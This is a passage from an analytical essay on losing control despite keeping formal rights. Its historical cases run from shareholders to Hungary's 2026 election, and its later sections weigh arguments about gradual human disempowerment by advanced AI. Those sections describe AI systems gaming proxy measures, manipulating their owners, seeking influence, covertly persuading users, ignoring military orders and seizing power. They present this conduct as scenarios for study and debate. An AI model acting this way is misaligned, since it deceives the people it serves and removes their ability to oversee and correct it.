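Investment funds have since gathered many of the scattered votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated in 2019 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about 5% of the average large US company in 1998 and more than 20% in 2017. Company managers now have to take these three firms seriously. But the people whose savings bought the shares mostly don't vote them, so they depend on fund managers to supervise company managers. A fund manager has only a weak incentive to do this well, because it pays the full cost of supervising a company while most of the benefit goes to its clients and to rival funds that own the same shares.

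Outside shareholders in a company with dual-class shares can lack control from the time they buy, as Facebook's did, rather than losing it gradually. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder can outvote all the others with just over one-eleventh of the shares. In 2019, Facebook's outside shareholders voted by roughly four to one to end such an arrangement, but the proposal failed because Mark Zuckerberg had most of the votes.

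### Native American land in trust

From 1887 the US government divided many reservations, which tribes had owned in common, into plots called allotments for individual Native Americans. The head of a family typically received 160 acres, and the government declared much of the remaining land surplus and opened it to settlers. Many people who later received unrestricted title also lost their plots through sales, debts or unpaid taxes. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres. These owners lost their legal rights to the land, so they are not an example of people who kept their rights but lost control.

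Families whose allotments stayed in trust are a better example. The government held the legal title as trustee, and the family had the right to use the land and receive any income from it. The trust was supposed to last 25 years, but Congress extended it indefinitely in 1934. An owner could not sell or lease the land without approval from what is now the Bureau of Indian Affairs. In practice, its officials often found the tenant, set the rent, collected it and paid it into an account they also managed. An owner who thought the rent was too low had to complain to the agency that had agreed to it.

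Inheritance weakened the owners further. When an owner died, the heirs each received a share of the whole plot instead of a separate piece. If every owner leaves four heirs, a plot that starts with one owner has 256 after four generations and 1,024 after five. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot that earned $1,080 a year in rent and had 439 owners. Two-thirds of them received less than a dollar a year, and the smallest share earned one cent every 177 years. The Bureau spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering the plot.

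Nobody could build a house on such a plot unless hundreds of co-owners agreed, and many of them lived far away or didn't know they owned a share. Often the only practical choice was to let the Bureau lease the plot to an outsider. The officials' control therefore grew with every generation, even when Congress gave them no new powers.

The owners couldn't easily check how well the officials were doing either. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation, sued the government in 1996 on behalf of the account holders. The case showed that the government could not reliably say how much money it had collected for them or how much it owed them.

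The trust took away the owners' control, but it also helped them keep their land. Land in trust was exempt from state property tax and hard to sell, whereas many families with unrestricted title soon lost all their land.

### Information, leverage and acting together

Lack of information mattered most to the allotment owners, who had no way to know whether they were receiving the right rent. Black voters in Louisiana knew what was happening, because the politicians responsible boasted about it. Shareholders can read audited accounts, but someone with a tiny stake gains almost nothing by studying them. Better information alone would not have given the voters or the shareholders control.

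Black workers had surprisingly little leverage over Southern landowners, whose plantations could not run without them. By Emerson's account of dependence, the landowners should have had to bargain, but they could easily replace any one worker. In Montgomery, Pildes writes, an employer saw one of his labourers queueing to vote and fired him on the spot. Landowners also supported laws that made it harder for workers to leave for better jobs, according to Acemoglu and Robinson.

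Shareholders have a similar problem, because selling their shares to other investors takes no money out of the company. Heavy selling can still hurt managers by lowering the share price. Allotment owners had even less leverage, since officials' salaries did not depend on the owners' satisfaction.

The members of each group therefore needed to act together, but they faced different obstacles. Shareholders and allotment owners mostly found that organising took more time and money than it was worth to each of them. Hungary's opposition parties had reason to cooperate but disagreed about much besides Orbán. Black citizens did organise, through churches, conventions and lawsuits, and their opponents responded with dismissals and killings. A rich investor can solve the shareholders' problem by buying a majority of the shares, but Black voters needed protection from someone stronger than the people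 threatening them, and after 1877 the federal government mostly stopped providing it.

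## Can a right that has fallen out of use restore control?

A hollow right can still be useful. Some people have changed what happened by using rights that had lain idle for decades or even centuries. Others have used a power that was legally theirs and failed, as Go-Toba did in 1221 and William IV did in 1834.

### An emperor, a governor-general and a king

In 1858 the shogun's ministers asked Emperor Kōmei to approve a trade treaty with the United States. Shoguns had run foreign policy without the court for more than two centuries, but this treaty was unpopular, and the ministers hoped the emperor's approval would quiet its critics. He refused, but the ministers signed it anyway, and their enemies could then accuse them of defying the emperor.

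Those enemies came to include Satsuma and Chōshū, two large domains with modern rifles. On 3 January 1868 troops from Satsuma and its allies took over the palace gates in Kyoto, and the court announced that Kōmei's son, the fifteen-year-old Emperor Meiji, would rule directly. Later that month about 15,000 of the shogun's soldiers fought an imperial force a third that size. On the second day the smaller army raised the emperor's brocade banner, which its organisers had secretly prepared months earlier. One lord then closed his castle to the shogun's retreating troops, and another opened fire on them. The shogun fled by ship and later gave up his capital without a battle.

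Most of the power the shogun lost went to samurai from Satsuma and Chōshū. When the emperor's court advisers pressed for him to govern in person, ministers abolished the advisers' posts in 1879. The emperor could settle a question that divided the ministers, as in 1880, when he rejected a large foreign loan. But when they agreed on war with China in 1894, it went ahead despite his complaint that it was their war and not his. So other people mostly ruled in the emperor's name, though he had more control than his recent predecessors.

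The governor-general of Australia represents the British monarch and almost always does what the prime minister advises. But the constitution lets the governor-general dismiss ministers, and on 11 November 1975 the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, used that power to dismiss the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, whose party had a majority in the House of Representatives. The opposition controlled the Senate, which had been holding up the budget for almost four weeks, so the government was running out of money. Kerr gave no warning, partly because Whitlam could have asked the Queen to replace Kerr first. He appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as caretaker prime minister on condition that Fraser call an election.

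That afternoon the House voted no confidence in Fraser by 64 to 54. By then the Senate had passed the budget, and Kerr dissolved parliament. Officials followed Fraser's instructions, and Whitlam campaigned instead of refusing to leave. A month later Fraser's coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the House. William IV's choice of prime minister had failed to win a majority in similar circumstances. Kerr succeeded because Fraser's allies in the Senate could release the money and voters then supported Fraser. The episode gave governors-general no lasting say over policy, and none has dismissed a federal government since.

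In Spain the outcome depended on whether soldiers obeyed the king. On 23 February 1981 about 200 Civil Guards stormed the lower house of parliament and took the deputies and the cabinet hostage, while General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into Valencia. The plotters told other commanders that King Juan Carlos supported them. The 1978 constitution had left him a mostly ceremonial role, but he was still supreme commander of the armed forces. He telephoned the regional commanders, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered them to defend the constitution. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and the guards surrendered around midday.

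Many officers obeyed the king because Franco, the dictator they had served, had chosen him as his successor. The commander in Madrid later told the defence minister that he had stopped the coup because the king ordered him to, and that he would have stormed parliament if the king had ordered that. The king could therefore have used the same authority to end Spanish democracy.

In Japan and Spain, many armed men were waiting to see which side others would take. An order from the recognised holder of authority helped them predict what everyone else would do, which made it safer to obey. This works only on people who are undecided. Go-Toba's order in 1221 was just as valid, but it failed to win over most of the eastern warriors, who had their land to lose.

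### Black voters after 1965

Justice Holmes had referred Jackson Giles to Congress in 1903, but Congress provided no effective remedy until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Act suspended literacy tests in places that had used them and had low registration or turnout. It also let federal examiners register voters in those places and required federal approval before any voting rule there could change. Earlier laws had relied mainly on suing officials one county at a time.

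The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights compared the share of Black adults registered to vote before the Act with the share about two years after it.

| State | Before the Act | By 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 52.6% |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| South Carolina | 37.3% | 51.2% |

Federal examiners registered roughly 150,000 people. Local registrars registered many more, partly because they knew that examiners could come if they refused.

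Black citizens had organised and sued for decades before they gained a powerful ally in 1965. Millions of Black Southerners had moved north, where they could vote and both parties wanted their support. In March 1965 television viewers saw state troopers beat peaceful marchers at Selma, Alabama, and President Johnson asked Congress for the law eight days later.

The neglected Fifteenth Amendment made the Voting Rights Act much easier to pass because it already gave Congress the power to enforce its ban on racial discrimination in voting. The Supreme Court upheld the Act on that basis in 1966. Without the amendment, supporters might have needed a new one, which any thirteen states could have blocked, and the former Confederacy alone had eleven. The states did ratify an amendment in 1964 that banned poll taxes in federal elections, so a new one was possible, but it would have taken longer and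 might have failed.

Being registered to vote did not guarantee influence. In 1966 Mississippi let counties elect their governing boards countywide, so a white majority could outvote districts where most voters were Black. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that such changes needed federal approval. In 2013 it struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, effectively ending the requirement.

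### Poland's divided government

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) governed from 2015 to 2023. Judges had chosen most of the members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges, but in 2017 and 2018 PiS gave politicians the main say over who sat on it. State television also campaigned for the party.

Turnout in the October 2023 election was 74%. PiS still came first, with 35% of the vote, but three opposition groups together won 248 of the 460 seats. Running separately lost them few seats because Poland gives out seats roughly in proportion to votes. Their leader, Donald Tusk, became prime minister in December.

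Tusk's coalition could pass laws but lacked the three-fifths of votes (276 if every member takes part) needed to override a presidential veto. Two successive presidents supported by PiS have held the veto since then. In February 2026 President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a law that would have let judges choose the council's members again, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi sądami?* (2026). At the end of November he vetoed a bill to settle the status of about 3,000 judges appointed through the altered council. Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026) reports his argument that the bill would divide judges into better and worse.

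The government now hopes to get round the vetoes through the Constitutional Tribunal, which has recently shifted from the president's side to the government's, according to a South Korean newspaper report, 김's *이러려고 사법 장악했나* (2026). An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) calls the dispute over the tribunal a full-on constitutional clash. On 3 November riot police stood between government supporters and opponents outside the court. A government that relies on a friendly court to defeat a veto may restore the rule of law or may only change who controls the judges.

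Polish voters regained the ability to choose a different government, but they have got only part of the programme they voted for. Some of the deadlock reflects their own choices, since they elected Nawrocki in 2025 by 50.9% to 49.1%.

### Hungary's election of April 2026

Hungary's voters faced greater obstacles. According to the International Election Observation Mission's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), the authorities had redrawn more than a third of the districts in 2024 without an independent body, and recent amendments had removed the limits on campaign spending. Public media favoured the government, and government advertising repeated the ruling party's messages. Fidesz-aligned members of the election commission regularly voted together on complaints.

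But the observers approved of the voting in 99% of the polling stations they visited, and of almost every count they watched. The Canadian politician Hedy Fry visited 14 polling stations. Her *OSCE ODIHR Election Observation Mission to Hungary* (2026) describes officials counting the ballots by hand four times.

| | Party-list vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.2% | 141 |
| Fidesz and its ally | 38.6% | 52 |
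| Our Homeland | 5.6% | 6 |

Turnout was almost 80%, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Tisza was a new party led by Péter Magyar, who had left Orbán's circle in 2024. Several older opposition parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote, which solved the problem of agreeing on candidates. The voting rules that had magnified Fidesz's earlier majorities now did the same for Tisza, giving it 71% of the seats. Orbán conceded on election night. Fidesz would have had to add about 930,000 fraudulent ballots, or switch half that many from Tisza, at polling stations across the country to draw level in the list vote.

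This is strong evidence that Hungarian voters could still remove their government, even though the election was unfair. It does not show that a narrow majority would have been enough.

Magyar took office in May with more than the two-thirds of seats needed to change the constitution. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, identifies this as a crucial difference from Poland. Fidesz had built a system meant to outlast its sixteen years in power, but the new government could change almost any part of that system. The government has closed an office that Fidesz set up to intimidate civil society groups, and created another to recover stolen public assets. Carothers expects the recovery to be slow, partly because Fidesz made much of its corruption legal.

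In July parliament voted 139 to 6 to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen. Fidesz's members boycotted the session. Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his term. According to The Straits Times' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026), he said he had no choice because the amendment followed the letter of the law, but warned that it set a precedent harmful to the rule of law. The amendment also made constitutional judges retire at 70, which removed the court's president, an Orbán ally. Fidesz had also used a retirement age to replace judges.

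*Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) cites analysts who warn of a possible backlash. Some evidence suggests that the new government accepts limits on itself. The eight-year limit on prime ministers that bars Orbán from returning also applies to Magyar (Bayer, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*, 2026). Tisza also wants to make a constitutional majority harder to win (Teraz.sk, *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente*, 2026).

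In August parliament elected András Baka president. Fidesz had earlier removed him as head of the Supreme Court. On 3 December the Constitutional Court struck down the new majority's law on state assets at Baka's request, because the judges thought it favoured private investors, according to Pester Lloyd's *Lex MBH-4iG gescheitert* (2026). It is encouraging that Baka challenged the majority that elected him. But Magyar has only just announced a public debate on a new constitution, so it is too early to know how much power his party will give up.

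### Shareholders who outvoted the managers

In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, began a campaign to replace four of the company's directors. The campaign cost about $12.5 million and the firm's shares were worth around $40 million, so it needed a gain of about 31% on those shares to recover the cost. High costs relative to a shareholder's own stake had discouraged such campaigns since Berle and Means's time.

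BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held roughly a fifth of ExxonMobil's shares, so Engine No. 1 could win many votes by persuading three fund managers. ExxonMobil had lost $22 billion in 2020, and Engine No. 1's candidates for the board had experience of running energy businesses. All three managers supported some of the candidates, and in May 2021 shareholders elected three of the candidates to the twelve-member board.

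This replaced a quarter of ExxonMobil's board, and the chief executive stayed. The company set new climate targets but kept expanding its oil production. In 2024 the pension fund CalPERS opposed all of the company's directors, and each won at least 87% of the votes. The company then began letting small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends.

A vote can also matter when it has no legal effect. In 2004, Disney's shareholders could vote for Michael Eisner, the chairman and chief executive, or withhold their votes, but a single vote in favour was enough to re-elect him as a director. They withheld 43% of the votes in the first count, and the result showed every unhappy shareholder how many others agreed. The board replaced Eisner as chairman that evening, and he gave up the chief executive's job the following year.

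### When is an unused right worth keeping?

These successes and failures suggest five conditions that help an unused right to work. Few of the successful cases met all of them.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The people who carry out orders will obey the formal holder | Spain's commanders in 1981 | The eastern warriors in 1221 |
| The holder or an ally has leverage over those in charge | Black voters with federal support after 1965 | Giles in 1903 |
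| Somebody else has the skill to take over | Engine No. 1's candidates in 2021 | The pump firm, which has no deputy |
| Nobody can easily fake the result | Hungary's election in 2026 | Louisiana's election in 1896 |
| The right is broad enough to undo earlier changes | Tisza's two-thirds majority | Tusk's ordinary majority |

We can't use these cases to estimate how often people regain control by using a right that has fallen out of use, because people remember the dramatic successes and rarely record the times when nobody dared to try.

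Keeping a right on paper usually takes little effort, so it can be worth doing even when none of these conditions holds. The conditions can return, as they did for the Fifteenth Amendment after some sixty years, and people who have given up a right must win it back before they can use it. An unused right can also restrain those in charge if they expect its holder to use it.

Keeping the right usable often costs more. Suppose the pump firm has a 2% chance each year of a dispute in which stopping the manager would save £20 million. With a deputy in waiting, the board's order raised the chance of stopping her by 0.85, so the right to give that order is worth 0.02 × 0.85 × £20 million, or £340,000 a year. Without a deputy, the order raised the chance by only 0.05, so the right is worth £20,000 a year. The board should therefore pay up to £320,000 a year to keep a deputy ready, even if it expects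 never to need one.

A right can do harm if it reassures people so much that they stop paying for the deputy. It can also be dangerous if a small group can gain control of the person who holds it, as Satsuma's leaders did when they took over the palace gates.

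## Why might advanced AI take control away from people who keep their rights?

The pump firm's board could regain control by training a deputy. If AI systems became better and cheaper than people at almost every job, no human deputy would be good enough, and humanity as a whole might be in the board's position. People would still have all their rights, but using them might do more harm than they could bear.

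### Where the idea came from

The scenario that Hanson criticised, from *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), is an early version of this idea. It begins with the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it prevented, and an investor can see wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it is a very powerful form of trial and error, which works only on goals that people can measure fairly quickly.

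Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and the victims report all of them. The police can prevent a burglary for £1,000, or spend £100 making the paperwork so tedious that one victim gives up on reporting. If the police consider only prevention, they can spend £100,000 to stop 100 burglaries, and reports fall to 900. An AI system that searches every option for the lowest number of reports will find that spending the same £100,000 on tedious paperwork cuts reports to zero, though the town still has 1,000 burglaries.

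Christiano expects people to notice such failures for a while and to correct the measures. But as the systems grow more complex, correcting the measures becomes too hard for people without help, so they hand that job to AI as well. Investors would still own profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

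The second half of Christiano's essay describes a sudden loss of control, so Kulveit and colleagues are only half right to cite it as a case against sudden disempowerment. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so increased their influence. Eventually people would depend on so much automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems would then have little reason to keep behaving well, and a war or a cyberattack could start a chain of failures. Christiano also imagines a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

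*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which happen abruptly, with "accumulative" ones. It imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into household devices to attack power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to handle, until a modest shock causes a general collapse. Conditions sometimes improve along the way, so people could easily mistake a pause for a recovery. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version that doesn't require a collapse, and in which the economy may grow throughout.

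Gradual loss of control may also be harder to test for than sudden loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the two as separate risks and notes that leading AI companies typically test for the sudden kind, as well as for whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. A company can test whether one model is able to deceive its supervisors, but that test won't show what will happen when millions of firms and officials use the model.

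### The argument in five premises

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit and colleagues. It has roughly five premises:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, largely because they need people's work and cooperation.
2. AI will do most of this work, so they will need people much less.
3. Votes, purchases and other deliberate choices will not be enough to keep them serving people.
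4. When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they also lose influence over the other two.
5. Beyond some point, people will be unable to reverse the loss.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the opening premise with a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because somebody pays the customer to work. None of these people needs to care about the others. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumers now account for about 70% of spending. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that we underestimate how much we rely on this arrangement because we have never seen a society without it.

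People could lose control to AI even if nobody plans it and no AI system seeks power. A firm that insists on human supervision will be slower than its competitors, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals. Workers and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which leaves them more dependent on AI. Each decision to rely more on AI may be sensible for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to get better at activities that are already profitable and harmful, such as making products addictive.

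### Do governments serve people because they need them?

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and soldiers for their wars, so people who could supply these were able to bargain for a say in government. English kings after 1689 had to summon Parliament every year for this reason. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument, saying that states provided schools and voting rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing conscripts.

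However, being needed is not enough to give people practical control. Southern landowners needed Black workers as a group but could easily replace any one of them. Being needed more plausibly gives people control when they can withhold what others need.

Some governments already have plenty of money without needing most of their people to produce it. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live largely on payments from abroad, usually for oil. Extracting oil takes few workers, yet Kuwait's fuel exports were worth 46% of its GDP in 1995.

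*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for other influences such as income and religion. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and for other minerals but, as the premise predicts, not for farm products, which take far more people to produce.

Ross describes several ways oil might have this effect. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can also buy support, or pay for more police and soldiers. And growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as better education, that usually help democracy. In Kuwait and Qatar, for example, rulers became less accountable to the old merchant families after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, pressure for representation grew in the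 1980s when foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell. But the political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross cites as a sceptic, found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts rather than demands for democracy.

Comparing countries with one another can mislead us about how oil affects democracy. Suppose a kingdom was undemocratic for centuries before it found oil and still is, while its neighbour has elections and no oil. Comparing the two makes oil look harmful, although the kingdom was already undemocratic without it. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic.

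In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that since about 1980 oil wealth has clearly made authoritarian countries less likely to become democratic. They explain the change by the nationalisations of the 1970s, which let governments keep profits that had gone to foreign companies. Lall, who used statistical methods to fill in missing data, also found the effect only after the nationalisations. But in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect on three common measures of democracy and civil rights.

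Declining oil production provides another test of the idea. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose production had declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic, though this alone is weak evidence because many other countries became more democratic in the same decades. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

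This makes it fairly likely that a government with a large income of its own can more easily refuse to share power. The evidence that such an income would destroy an existing democracy is weaker. Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of GDP in 1995, and it has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Norway had held elections for generations before it found oil, just as many countries today have held them for generations before the arrival of advanced AI.

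AI differs from oil in two ways. Oil pays for police and soldiers but can't replace them, so even Kuwait's rulers need many people to obey orders. AI might be able to replace them. On the other hand, oil profits often go straight to the government, while AI profits might go mostly to companies. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on a few AI companies would depend on those companies instead of on its citizens.

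### Would job figures warn us that AI was replacing people?

If AI were starting to replace people, employers might first hire fewer beginners in the jobs that AI does best. Experienced staff know things that nobody has written down, so their jobs could last longer.

Fewer jobs for young people would not be enough to show that AI was the cause. If young people also found it harder to get jobs that AI could hardly affect, something else, such as a weak economy, would have to be part of the explanation.

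Good employment figures would be just as hard to interpret, because employment and wages could hold up until machines did most of the work.

Suppose each unit of a product requires ten tasks, and 100 workers are split equally among them. Once machines do five of the tasks, twice as many people can work on each of the others, and output doubles. Once machines do nine, all 100 people work on the last task, and output is ten times what it was. If the machines are cheap, most of the gain goes to the workers, since nothing gets finished without them. But once a machine can do the tenth task too, no employer will pay a worker more than the machine costs to run.

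Wages can also fall before the last task is automated. If the firm has only enough machines for five times the original output, 50 people can do the last task, and the other 50 will compete for their jobs. Real production is more flexible than this, but Kulveit and colleagues sketch a similar path, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. High employment is equally consistent with this path and with the view that people will always find new work, so it is not evidence against a later collapse in wages.

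Hiring fewer beginners might also matter more for control than for employment. A firm that does this now will have fewer experts in fifteen years, and by then it may have nobody who can check what its AI systems do. The pump firm's board had the same problem after its deputies left.

### Could votes protect people whose work nobody needed?

Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the argument. Most no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This suggests people can keep a government's attention without supplying anything it needs.

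But pensioners live among people who do work. Their children staff the tax offices and the army, and most workers expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, voters would have to rely on the vote alone, and the Louisiana case shows that a vote can be worth little when the people who run elections want to ignore it. Purchases offer even less protection, because people can spend only what they have. Those with no wages would need investments, which bring problems of their own, or payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such payments would give the state economic leverage over citizens whose taxes it used to depend on.

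Votes also protect people only if voters can work out what is good for them. Kulveit and colleagues think human culture has helped with this, though we rarely notice it, because ideas compete for followers and an ideology that ruined its followers would usually run out of them. AI systems can now write, choose and pass on ideas, so an idea might survive without benefiting anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, which sometimes became hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so text about Sydney ended up in the training data for later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people shared the stories for entertainment, so the example is at most a small hint of what the researchers fear.

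AI systems might also persuade people directly. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which AI assistants put steady pressure on people's opinions and adapt it to their responses. People might find this harder to resist than an ordinary campaign because they would barely notice it.

Suppose a chatbot argued against its users' views of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them, and this moved opinion by 1 percentage point in eight weeks. At that rate, opinion would move 6.5 points in a year, which could decide many elections. But the effect might level off once the chatbot had won over the users who were easiest to persuade, and rival chatbots might move opinion the other way.

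An AI system could also try to persuade people openly. People can recognise open persuasion and rivals can answer it, but an answer helps only those who hear it.

The broader claim about culture doesn't depend on persuasion. People might lose influence over culture simply because AI systems wrote most of what they read and recommended the rest.

### How strongly would the losses reinforce one another?

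The economy, culture and the state can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also work against the public. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both governments and popular attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have reason to lobby against some rules, and would have more money to spend on lobbying as they grew.

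Even if every loss led to another, people would not necessarily lose everything. Suppose they lose 10 of their 100 points of influence over the economy. Each point they lose there costs them *k* points of influence over the state, and each point they lose over the state costs them another *k* points over the economy. Their total loss in the economy is

10 + 10*k*² + 10*k*⁴ + … = 10/(1 − *k*²)

as long as *k* is below 1 and they still have influence to lose.

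| Effect of each lost point (*k*) | Total loss of influence over the economy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 53 |
| 0.95 or more | All 100 |

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think *k* is above zero, but the argument works only if *k* is large, and nobody has measured it. The effect could even have the opposite sign. If voters who lost their jobs became angry enough to win back half a point of influence over the state for every point they lost in the economy, and each point of influence they won back restored half a point in the economy, the total loss would be only 8.

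In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society in their scenarios drifts towards disaster almost without resistance. People have fought back when machines threatened their livelihoods, as English textile workers did in 1811 and 1812 and farm workers did in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may find it easier to organise.

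Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union may protect workers, while China's government may keep tighter control over how people use AI. Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them, and others will resent them as a threat to their freedom. A country's politics would therefore affect the outcome as much as the technology.

People might resist advanced AI even before it arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of a great AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI's development. Expectations can bring about the expected outcome, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expecting to lose control to AI might instead prevent the loss, because people could restrict AI in time.

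This is a convincing argument against a smooth and universal decline, but resistance does not always succeed, as the textile workers' defeat shows. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, because the studios still needed them. People therefore have the most leverage before AI can replace them, when the harm is still small and many see little reason to fight.

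Countries that held back would also have to worry about those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could be those whose people had the least influence. Jedlička's argument about differences between countries is therefore only partly reassuring. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in charge.

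### Would the loss be permanent, or would a takeover come first?

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and permanently lack any realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a long period without recovery. Black Southerners recovered the vote after some sixty years, though someone writing in 1930 might have called their loss permanent.

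Some researchers argue that the loss of control could be permanent because AI would remove the usual ways of reversing it. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion new employees to whom people had delegated the world's work. People who wanted to undo this would have nobody else to do the work, and the employees would be powerful enough to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the worst governments of the past depended on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, whereas a government run by machines might survive. Democracy advanced in the oil countries once oil production fell, but there is no similar reason to expect AI production to fall.

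All this supports the possibility of a permanent loss of control, but there is no direct evidence for it. Most of the evidence concerns the earlier steps of the argument. The loss might not be permanent if AI systems broke down, competed with one another or came to need people for something unforeseen.

Another objection is that gradual disempowerment would be too slow to matter. AI systems that could replace nearly everyone could probably also seize power, so those that wanted power would not wait decades for people to hand it over. A gradual process that took 30 years would have about a 55% chance of finishing first if the chance of a sudden takeover were 2% a year, and about a 21% chance if it were 5% a year. Christiano accepts part of this objection, writing that his scenario of widespread use becomes less likely the faster AI improves.

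The objection is weaker if AI systems don't seek power, or if none of them could seize it alone. Each might do a good job for its own employer while nobody could redirect the system as a whole, which is somewhat how markets already work. The objection also treats gradual loss of control and sudden takeover as alternatives, when the first could lead to the second. In Christiano's essay, the sudden failure is disastrous because people have spent years becoming dependent on automation. A takeover might then interrupt the gradual process, but only after that process had made the takeover easier.

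### Earlier usurpers still needed people

The historical cases are least helpful on this point, because the people who took control depended on others who could, in principle, withdraw their support. Augustus needed legionaries, the Hōjō needed the eastern warriors, and Southern landowners needed farmhands. The Hōjō's generals withdrew their support in 1333, and Spain's commanders refused to support the coup plotters in 1981.

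Automated police and soldiers might never change sides. Kulveit and colleagues note that human forces restrain governments because they can refuse particular orders and because they come from the population they would have to fire on. AI might also let a government predict protests and stop them before they began. These changes would not always harm the holders of formal authority, and much would depend on whom the machines were aligned to. If Childeric III's palace guard had been machines that obeyed only him, he might have stayed king until he died.

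The closest precedent may be what happened to Native Americans, because settlers mostly wanted their land and had little need for their labor. Kulveit and colleagues use the present culture of Indigenous peoples in North America to illustrate relative disempowerment. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their communities have little influence over the societies around them.

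Even in those cases, other people could intervene. Congress stopped the division of reservations in 1934, six years after a government-commissioned report described the poverty it caused. Black Southerners regained the vote with the help of a federal government that white Southerners did not control. If humanity as a whole lost control, no other people could intervene, and any ally strong enough to help would probably have to be an AI system.

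## Would people who own the capital and have loyal AI agents stay in control?

The strongest reply to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that someone who owns the machines does not need a job or the government's goodwill. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Tom Davidson both make this reply.

People own nearly all the world's capital, meaning the land, factories, software and other assets that produce income. If AI did all the work, the income would go to whoever owned the AI. The owners would not need to understand the new economy, because their AI representatives could invest and bargain as well as any rival could. Greenblatt concludes that people who saved their income would keep roughly the share of influence they started with, even without coordinating.

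Davidson adds that AI systems would struggle to build up fortunes of their own. Anyone with enough computers can copy an AI system, so competition between copies would push their pay down to what they cost to run. A government could also tax away more than half of anything they earned.

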